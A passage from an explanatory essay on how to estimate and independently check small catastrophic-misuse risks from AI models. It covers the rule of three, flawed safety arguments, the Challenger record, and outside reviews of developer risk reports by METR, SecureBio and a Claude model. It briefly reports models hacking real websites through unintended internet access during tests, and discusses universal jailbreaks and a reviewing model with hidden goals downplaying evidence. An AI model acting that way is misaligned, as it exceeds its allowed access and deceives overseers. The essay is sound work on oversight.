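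Experts can't easily learn from their mistakes in estimating this kind of risk. In a 2005 survey, they put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether an attack happened or not, that one outcome couldn't show if their estimate was right.

The median estimates from Righetti's eleven reviewers were close to the original ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But the reviewers were reviewing Righetti's analysis and filling in the same model. People who have just read a careful argument for 1% are likely to answer near 1%, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute are a better comparison, although Righetti's work also drew on a survey that the institute helped to run.

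The best defence of the models is that a verbal rating depends on the same guesses. Someone who calls the risk "very low" must believe that few people will try, that few will succeed, or that the safeguards will stop nearly all of them. Writing down numbers lets readers find out which of these beliefs the conclusion depends on most and argue about that one. For example, Brent and McKelvey dispute how much a lack of hands-on knowledge holds novices back. In Righetti's model, that disagreement is about the second and third rows of the input table, and readers can change those rows in Righetti's published calculator to see how much the result changes.

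False precision is easier to deal with. Righetti's table gives the annual risk with AI as 1.05%, with a range up to 12.75%, but no one knows either number to two decimal places. Rounding to the nearest power of ten, or half power of ten, would lose nothing. Terrorism analysts often recommend combining rough numbers with a written account of the threat, because there are so few attacks to learn from.

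Even a very wide range excludes some values. The low end of Anthropic's range for novel weapons comes to 1 in 200,000 per year, which contradicts any claim that the risk is below 1 in a million. If Anthropic had only called the risk "low", its statement would have been compatible with that claim.

A harder objection is that every model of this kind covers only the attacks its author thought of. Righetti's model leaves out larger groups, and a model of Anthropic's risk written in February would have left out the contractors. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls this the central limitation of current risk analysis and attributes part of it to inferring future dangers only from past ones. It proposes that one process invent and refine catastrophic scenarios while another estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, much as an insurer does before writing a policy. The probabilities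 would still be guesses, but almost any guess is better than omitting a scenario, which treats its probability as zero.

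## What clean records and expert arguments can show about very small risks

Developers can't measure most of the inputs to a risk estimate, but they can point to things that haven't gone wrong. By February 2026, Anthropic had gone nine months without learning of a public universal jailbreak. Its staff later read 30 red-teaming transcripts from the contractors' platforms and found no clear misuse. Clean records like these put an upper limit on a risk, but the limit is often much higher than people expect.

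### The rule of three

Suppose that an event has the same probability, *p*, in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
>
> When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

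This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no cases of a complication in more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%.

The rule also works for events that arrive at random at a steady rate. After *T* years without one, the upper bound is 3/*T* per year.

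Splitting a record into smaller trials lowers the bound per trial, but not the number of cases it allows overall. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with unfiltered models. If none of them was misuse, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 44 million per exchange. At that rate, another 133 million exchanges could still bring about three cases.

### Three clean records

**Jailbreaks.** Nine months is three-quarters of a year, so the upper bound is 3 ÷ 0.75, or four public universal jailbreaks a year. At that rate, Anthropic would stay within its forecast of at most 73 days a year if each jailbreak worked for a week, but not if each worked for three weeks. Nine clean months therefore can't show that the forecast would hold. The rule also assumes a steady rate, but Anthropic repeatedly changed its filters during this period, both to strengthen them and to cut costs.

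Going by The Next Web's figures, staff read 30 of 378 high-risk red-teaming transcripts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on the share that were concerning. A more exact calculation, which allows for the fixed size of the batch, gives a bound of 34 transcripts. All 34 could have come from one person. Anthropic thinks a novice would need dozens of answers, so the sample can't rule out that a contractor got that much help. Reading about 200 transcripts without finding misuse would have cut the bound to three, and reading all 378 would have removed the sampling error.

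Showing from history alone that the chance of a catastrophic attack is below 1 in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 years without one. Most of the years on record are also from before AI could help anyone carry out an attack. Anthropic released its first model with the stricter safeguards in May 2025, and the 19 months since then without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about two a year. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but that belief is based on other evidence, such as how rarely people have attempted such attacks and how hard the work is.

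### Failures that nobody notices

These bounds assume that people notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d* of failures, the number of clean years needed and each bound on the number of failures grow by a factor of 1/*d*.

| Share of failures noticed | Public jailbreaks per year, upper bound | Concerning transcripts among 378, upper bound | Clean years needed to show a risk below 1 in 10,000 |
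|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 36 | 30,000 |
| Half | 8 | 72 | 60,000 |
| One in ten | 40 | 359 | 300,000 |

If *d* could be close to zero, a clean record gives no useful bound.

The detection rate probably differs a lot between these cases. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as public only if people can easily find it with an internet search, so its staff should notice most public jailbreaks, but they might notice almost none of the ones criminals share privately. Misuse by a contracted red-teamer could also be hard to recognise, because a red-teamer's job is to ask for harmful answers. A catastrophe would be obvious, but investigators might never learn that a model had helped.

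Anthropic has missed serious failures before. Its models sometimes had unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests. According to thezvi, this happened 141,006 times, and in three of those cases a model hacked real websites. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest incident was in April 2026 and that Anthropic didn't detect it for about three months. In June, Anthropic's record on such incidents would therefore have looked clean. The company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

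A developer can measure *d* by planting failures and seeing how many its staff find. Suppose Anthropic had hidden 30 realistic examples of misuse among the transcripts and the readers had spotted all of them. By the rule of three, the readers would miss at most about 10% of such cases, so the bound of 36 would rise only to about 40. That figure is somewhat too cautious because it combines two pessimistic bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for this reason and proposes another formula for comparing and combining risks.

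### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined a similar problem in airliner software. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This was not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, to show that software met this requirement, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one machine.

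Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts with an observer's beliefs and updates them as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no opinion and the system runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, then:

> Chance of running for a further time *t* without failing = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. On this basis, nine months without a public jailbreak would give a 50% chance of nine more months without one, and about a 13% chance of five more years.

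An observer can be more confident than this only if they had good reasons for confidence before the test. In one of their examples, someone wants a system that will probably run for a million hours before it fails, but can test it for only a thousand. A test without failures would justify concluding that the system is that reliable only if the person had essentially believed it already. Similarly, when a developer with a clean record of a few months calls a risk "very low", nearly all of the developer's confidence must come from something other than that record.

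Another source of confidence that Littlewood and Strigini considered was a company's success with earlier products. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, an observer who started with no opinion should expect it to work next time with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). A developer that had safely launched ten models would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing with the next. Even that figure holds only if the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each is much more capable than the last.

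An engineer can give a bridge a safety margin by building it to hold far more than its expected load. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of inputs, so there may be no load to measure. Jailbreaks are similar, since a filter might block a million crude attempts and still miss one clever prompt. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining test results with a good track record helps, but not dramatically.

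Testing can still establish more modest claims. If a filter blocked all 30,000 harmful prompts in a test, its developer could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts of that kind. But attackers look for prompts of a different kind. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test results apply only to inputs like those in the test, and that nobody knew how to infer reliability in one environment from reliability in another.

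Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the argument about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since that depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made much longer tests practical. But the longer a test is, the more its value depends on whether the test itself can be trusted, including the method for deciding if the system has passed. This also applies to automated jailbreak testing, where a developer can run a million attacks overnight but learn little if the program that grades the answers can't recognise a useful one.

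The British nuclear industry dealt with the problem through guidelines from the early 1990s, which barred safety assessments from assuming that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety systems. Reviewers of AI safeguards could set a similar limit on how reliable they assume any one filter to be, though they would first have to decide what counts as a demand when the person making it is trying to cause a failure.

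### When the argument itself may be wrong

Since records can't support very small probabilities, developers have to rely on arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

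> P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose that a developer argues convincingly that the yearly risk is 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The total is:

> (0.000001 × 0.95) + (0.001 × 0.05) ≈ 0.000051, or about 1 in 20,000

This total is about 50 times the developer's figure, and 98% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Even if the developer improved the argument until its figure was 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 20,000. Halving the chance of a flaw, however, would nearly halve the total.

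Serious flaws in published papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Long arguments also have more chances for error. One analysis of a particle collider in New York put the risk of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

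The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later found a gap in the collider's safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions. But nobody could observe a world in which the Earth had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected estimate was less than 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

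Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular situation, and in the calculations. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how a model can fail even when the theory is right. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had not accounted for one form of lithium. Anthropic made a similar mistake in February. Its account of how the filters worked could have been correct, but it left 50,000 contractors out of its model of who used Claude. Since that flaw came to light within months, a 5% chance of a serious flaw seems too low for a new argument of this kind.

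When a risk estimate is very low, doubt about the argument behind it usually raises the total risk. An estimate of 1 in a million can fall by at most 1 in a million, but it could rise by far more. The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower is a good one when the estimate is moderate. If the original estimate is 10%, for example, a small chance of a flaw makes almost no difference.

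It is harder to decide what the risk would be if the argument failed. Littlewood and Strigini mention the most cautious assumption, that the system would then be certain to fail. For catastrophic attacks this is far too pessimistic, since most people with an unfiltered model would never attempt one. The estimated risk without safeguards is a better guide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, respondents estimated that AI without added safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by about 1.2 percentage points across the industry. If the whole argument for safeguards has a 5% chance of failing, this alone contributes about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700, per year. A much lower industry-wide estimate needs either a smaller chance that the argument fails or a good reason to think that its failure would be less harmful.

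Ord and colleagues argue that the formula still permits ordinary actions, even though no argument is certain and someone can always imagine a disaster. Dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for biological weapons, because the route from a model's help to an attack is fairly clear.

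### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

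The Shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight, so it couldn't settle the disagreement. But NASA also had records of nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

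NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost the Shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' rough estimate. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million.

There were also near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design didn't allow for any erosion. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

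NASA also kept part of its record clean by changing what counted as a failure. American aviation regulators treated a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had failed. AI developers could do the same by counting only jailbreaks that are universal, public and highly effective, which would leave many warning signs out of the record. In February, Anthropic disclosed the jailbreaks that its testers had found privately, which gives readers more evidence than a count of zero would.

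*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* decision with decisions about AI, points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials either. It argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to use rough probabilities based on expert judgement. The Shuttle case gives that view some support, but only because some of the experts had closely studied the hardware and the record of similar rockets.

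### When other evidence can narrow an estimate

Near misses are more common than disasters, so people can learn from them sooner. The Shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers had apparently fixed many of the causes. Feynman guessed that at least one new problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds, about 500 flights' worth, which gave a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. His estimate was rough, but managers had claimed 1 in 100,000 for engine failure, and the near misses made that very hard to defend.

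Near misses also give a lower bound on how often safeguards fail, which a record of zero can't. Anthropic found two serious gaps in filter coverage between May 2025 and July 2026, the unfiltered contractor platforms and the stolen key. If such gaps arise independently at a steady rate, two in 14 months fits any rate from about one every five years to six a year. Both gaps involved the same platforms, so they may not have been independent, and there could be others that nobody has found. Still, this is decent evidence against a claim that such gaps happen once in a century.

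To estimate the risk of catastrophe from the number of gaps, a developer needs separate evidence about the later steps. Suppose it found 100 brief gaps in five years and could show that none led to an attack. At most about 3% of gaps would then lead to one, but with 20 gaps a year, that still allows 0.6 attacks a year. Five attack-free years would have given the same bound without counting any gaps. Counting gaps helps only if other evidence shows how likely an attacker is to be present during a gap, or to succeed with the model's help.

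Breaking a risk into steps can make a very low estimate much easier to support. If an attack requires two things to go wrong, 300 clean trials of each would put an upper bound of 1 in 100 on each failure rate. If the failures are independent, both would happen at most about once in 10,000 attempts. Testing the whole sequence directly would require 30,000 clean trials to support the same bound.

The assumption that safeguards fail independently is often the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same software so that one version could work where another failed. This improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that were difficult for one version tended to be difficult for the others. A model's trained refusals and its filters could likewise fail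 on the same requests. Suppose that 1% of harmful requests are unusually well disguised, and that each layer misses half of those and about 0.5% of the rest. Each layer would then miss about 1% of all harmful requests, and both would miss about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent.

Independent arguments help for the same reason as independent safeguards. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a flaw raised a risk of 1 in a million to about 1 in 20,000. If a second argument for the same conclusion had an independent 5% chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the total risk would fall to about 1 in 290,000. But if the second argument were flawed in half the cases where the first was, the total risk would be about 1 in 39,000. Two arguments that both assume attackers need weeks of help would give little extra protection if that assumption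 were wrong.

Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a risk model predicts the right number of smaller, more common events. For example, a risk model might include an estimate of ten serious attempts at a biological attack each year. If that estimate is right, the police should be uncovering some of those attempts. If they find none for years, either the estimate is too high or nearly all of them are going unnoticed. This check can expose a bad estimate of how many people try, but it is little help in estimating how many would succeed with a better AI model.

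## What outside reviewers have checked and what a full check needs

Readers with only a developer's published documents can redo its calculations and look for gaps in its argument, but they can't tell whether the filters were running or whether the tests went as the developer describes. Outside reviewers can sometimes find out, depending on what the developer lets them see.

### Working from public documents

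The LessWrong reviewers who questioned the budget for Anthropic's RNA task used only public evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1. They agreed with Anthropic that the model had probably not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but thought the company had relied too heavily on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

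Three experts can't establish much, even if they all agree. Suppose all three found the model of little use, and they were a random sample of the experts Anthropic might have asked. By the calculation behind the rule of three, up to 63% of the others could still think it useful. If nine experts agreed, the limit would be 28%.

The reviewers also pointed out that Anthropic hadn't introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May 2026. They expect tests that need expert graders to become impractical as models improve faster and companies have less time before each release.

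Their most serious complaint was the lack of outside assessment. Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for some other dangers. It disclosed no similar review for chemical and biological weapons, although it was becoming less confident in its own conclusions about that risk.

The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic adds only a little support for its verdict, because both used the same document. If Anthropic had misreported what an expert said, the reviewers would have repeated the mistake. The reviewers therefore want an assessor to get all the unpublished data behind the verdict and answers to follow-up questions, then publish its own conclusions. They cite a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a description of this kind of assessment. With this access, an assessor could read the protocols people wrote with the model's help, recount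 the critical failures, and see how often the graders disagreed.

### Reading unpublished evidence

METR found a misreported answer of this sort in another chapter of the February report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the claim that the risk from models automating research was "very low". Most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research.

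The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a million, so a survey like this can't support "very low", however many people fill it in.

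Five of the 16 employees didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no.

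METR also worried that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could push the results in a reassuring direction. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it didn't think Anthropic's report had established this. METR based its view on its own testing of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research.

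A reviewer of a biological rating could get much less help from the second kind of evidence. If a model could replace researchers, companies would use it openly and people would soon notice, but someone using a model to make a weapon would try to hide it. A biological reviewer therefore has to rely more on the developer's records and needs better access to them.

METR wrote two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct its report. The original lists the miscounted answer as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, while the updated version omits that problem. METR recommends the original. The updated version explains in a footnote and an appendix that its finding of no problem with the presentation assumes the correction, so anyone who quotes that finding should mention the assumption.

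METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, including five passages withheld from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The year before, Anthropic (2025) had asked METR to comment on whether the redactions in the pilot report were appropriate.

METR didn't review the February chapters on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks the expertise to investigate such fields deeply. It thought Anthropic still needed to argue explicitly that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, so its agreement about automated research "in any domain" may not cover weapons research.

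Even a similar review of the biological chapters could easily have missed the contractor gap. METR relied on documents and answers from Anthropic's staff. In March 2026, the people who wrote those chapters didn't know that the filters were off on the contractors' platforms, so they could have answered every question honestly and still misled a reviewer.

### Testing the model itself

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what a reviewer can learn from access to the model. OpenAI supplied several versions, including one with the biological classifiers off and another with no biological safeguards. The version with the classifiers off scored about 61% on the virology test, nearly three times the expert average. SecureBio excluded refused questions, so the score measures what the model knows rather than how much help the public can get.

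With this access, SecureBio found that the early version, without its filters, rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening. OpenAI fixed this before launch. Someone testing only the public product would have seen every such request refused and concluded that there was no problem.

SecureBio reviewed the model on a tight schedule. It got access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Fixing a problem that needed months of new training would have meant delaying the release.

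Testing of this kind also can't show who uses the model without filters. SecureBio could confirm that the production versions it received blocked the dangerous requests. It would have needed access to OpenAI's systems to find out whether every customer, employee and contractor used one of those versions.

### A review by Claude

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave that sort of access to one of its own models, letting a copy of Claude Mythos 5 look through internal Slack channels, documents and code. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. Anthropic printed the review in the chapter on misaligned models, so it isn't a check on the biological rating.

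Claude began by disclosing that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the chapter candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstracted account.

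Claude also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had argued for and against raising the risk level. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the report anyway.

A review like this is useful because no outside team could read that many internal messages in a month, and a model with access to the code can compare what a report describes with what the software does. If someone had asked the model in February to find every setting that turned off the blocking classifiers, it might have found the flag that left the contractors unfiltered. But in August Anthropic asked whether the draft matched what the company knew, and in February the company's own knowledge was incomplete.

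The review isn't independent, however, because Anthropic trained the reviewing model, chose its question and decided what to publish. A model with hidden goals would also have a reason to play down evidence of hidden goals in similar models. That conflict of interest matters less for a chapter on biological weapons, but a model could still share its developer's assumptions, such as how many answers a novice needs.

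Outsiders could make such reviews more valuable by choosing the questions and publishing the full answers. They could also plant a few errors in the draft, or a misconfigured test account in the systems, and see whether the model finds them. If it found only half, readers would know that a review reporting no problems was weak evidence that there were none.

### When Anthropic has to ask outsiders

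Anthropic says in its policy that it will work towards regular public reviews of its Risk Reports. The policy requires a review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model could therefore cross both weapons thresholds without a review being required.

Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of a whole report or of particular sections. The Trust must approve the reviewers. Both The Next Web and thezvi noted that it hadn't requested a review of the August report, and thezvi wants it to request one next time, at minimum. The Trust may ask for a private review, which could improve Anthropic's decisions but wouldn't give the public another opinion.

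Once a full review starts, the rules are fairly strong. Anthropic must show every section to at least one reviewer and may withhold text only when the law requires it or when it needs to protect its legal rights. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic asks reviewers to say whether they disagree with any key claim and whether the missing passages matter to that disagreement. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

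METR had less freedom in its pilot review of the February report. Anthropic could remove sensitive information and had a general right to veto publication, but it used neither power. It let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the result had never appeared. METR hopes to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future.

Under the policy, reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR's review of one chapter took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April. By then, Anthropic had given its partners Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's verdict didn't cover.

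The rules guarantee reviewers the report itself, but not access to models, raw test results or logs. Anthropic also expects to spend "some time" answering questions. For a future law, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that independent evaluators get access to a developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions about the models and their safeguards. Anthropic could offer this before a law requires it.

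Anthropic also requires reviewers to have experience of testing for dangerous AI capabilities, but not specifically of biosecurity. It can send each section to a different specialist, which would help, but they may miss a problem that spans two fields. The contractor gap, for example, was a fault in Anthropic's computer systems that undermined a biological rating. A biologist might have assumed that the systems worked, and a security specialist might never have read the biology section.

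Under the policy, employees also act as a check, because those who see the unredacted report can object if the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show the full text to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show it to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time, but not that the rating in it was correct.

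### What a full check needs

None of these reviewers had all the access needed to settle whether a biological rating is right. The table lists what a reviewer would need, with the closest example of each from the cases above.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it | Closest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed claim | The reviewer and the company judge different risks | METR restated the February claim before assessing it |
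| Raw test data | The summary hides a mistake | METR saw the survey questions, but only summaries of the follow-ups |
| Models without safeguards | Refusals make the model look less capable | SecureBio tested such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Tests on every access route | An unfiltered group goes unnoticed | Anthropic compared its filters on three cloud services |
| Incident logs | The reviewer hears only about failures the company recognised | Claude searched Anthropic's internal records |
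| Redacted passages | An important weakness stays hidden | METR read the unredacted sabotage report |
| Biosecurity expertise | The reviewer can't tell useful help from plausible nonsense | SecureBio's virologists questioned GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Independent funding | The reviewer has a reason to be lenient | SecureBio takes no payment for some of its assessments |
| Freedom to publish | The public sees only favourable verdicts | SecureBio publishes its own reports |

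The reviewer and the developer should agree on the claim before anyone looks at the evidence. If the developer will say only that the risk is "low", the reviewer should write down the range of probabilities it takes "low" to mean. Otherwise, a reviewer who thinks "low" means 1 in 10,000 could endorse a rating that the developer thinks means 1 in 100. The reviewer should also publish its own estimate, because "we agree that the risk is low" is just as vague as the developer's claim.

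With better public reporting, reviewers would have to ask for less private data. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a standard for how developers report evaluations, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it explain clearly what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. But a full account can still contain errors. In the planning trial with Claude Opus 4, for instance, a reviewer would want every plan, every grader's marks and the marking scheme, to see whether the 63% came from a general improvement or from a few very good plans.

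Reviewers also need some test questions that the developer has never seen. SecureBio keeps a private set of questions for each of its evaluations and compares the model's scores on the private and shared questions. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen them in training. Private questions matter more for testing safeguards than for testing knowledge, because a company could train a model to refuse the known test questions without making it refuse similar ones.

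Sampling the access routes is a poor substitute for testing all of them. If a company has 20 routes to its models and the filters are off on one, a reviewer who picks five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. Sending a few test prompts down all 20 would take little more work. As in a company's own checks, the reviewer should work from computing records, use ordinary accounts, and not tell the teams in charge when the test will happen.

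Incident logs should include failures that the company considers harmless. Anthropic thought the contractor gap had very probably done no damage, yet the gap was important enough to change a rating. A log of known incidents would have shown no problem on the contractors' platforms, so the reviewer also needs records of ordinary traffic to look for places where the filters recorded nothing.

Money is the most obvious threat to a reviewer's independence. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments, never lets payment depend on the results, and discloses who paid. In June, Anthropic suggested that governments could fund evaluators directly or arrange for the industry to pay into a common fund. It also suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

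A common fund wouldn't remove every incentive to be lenient, because evaluators also depend on developers for access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh verdict may not get the next model early. Assigning evaluators at random would help, as would a legal right to examine a model whether or not its developer likes the evaluator.

A developer needs some control over what a reviewer publishes, because a report could contain trade secrets. SecureBio's arrangement is much better than giving companies a veto. Companies can identify confidential business information before publication but can't remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio leaves something out, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

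Finally, someone has to repeat the check. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond after release to 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' scores barely moved between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. This doesn't necessarily mean more risk, and may only reflect better filters. But the model behaved differently in November than in October, so a review of the earlier version might no longer have applied.

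### Keeping dangerous details secret

Some of this evidence could help an attacker. A model without safeguards may give dangerous answers, a marking scheme for weapons plans would show what a good plan contains, and a record of successful jailbreaks would help anyone attempting one. Developers therefore have good reason to keep this material from the public and from most reviewers.

But much of what a full check needs isn't dangerous in this way. Nobody could make a weapon from the number of access routes, the dates they were tested, the number of experts in a trial or the source of a reviewer's funding. A developer can give this information to an ordinary auditor and can usually publish it.

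A developer could have reviewers with security clearances check the dangerous material. They would read it in a secure place and answer a few questions agreed in advance: whether the evidence is what the developer says it is, whether it changes the conclusion, and whether publishing it would really be dangerous. The public would see the answers but not the material. Anthropic's review rules allow it to withhold anything the law forbids it to share, so a reviewer without a clearance can't see a passage covered by national security law. Using reviewers with clearances would also solve that problem.

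A cleared reviewer could test how much redactions matter by writing down a probability after reading only the public report, and another after reading the full version. If the estimate moved from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000, readers could stop worrying about the missing text, but if it moved to 1 in 500, the public version would be misleading even if every redaction had a good reason. Anthropic's June framework sets a similar standard, that people using public information should be able to reach about the same conclusion as someone who has seen everything.

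Government institutes could also act as reviewers. They can employ people who already know about secret weapons programmes, and they can store dangerous results more securely than a small nonprofit. Anthropic has worked this way on nuclear weapons, and in 2025 it described a filter it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile. The agency gave Anthropic's staff a list of warning signs that was safe to share and kept the more sensitive knowledge to itself. The British AI Security Institute already looks for jailbreaks in Claude, so it could plausibly take on the parts of a review that involve dangerous answers.

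Governments have conflicts of interest too. The US government uses Claude on classified networks and vets the people who have access to it there, so an American agency that reviewed the whole rating would partly be reviewing its own government's vetting. An agency may also want to avoid embarrassing a supplier, or may classify its conclusion along with the evidence. The government and the developer should therefore agree before the review begins that a verdict will be published, and in what form. Having two institutes from different countries reach their verdicts separately would be safer still.

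### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require developers to publish their assessments, and do much less to establish whether those assessments are correct. Anthropic's February rating is a useful test of these laws because the company apparently believed the rating, but it turned out to be wrong. The most important laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act, which developers can comply with by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

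| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties | Outside check on whether a rating is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report critical incidents within 15 days | None required, but false statements can be illegal |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | None required |
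| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Partial, depending on what auditors examine |
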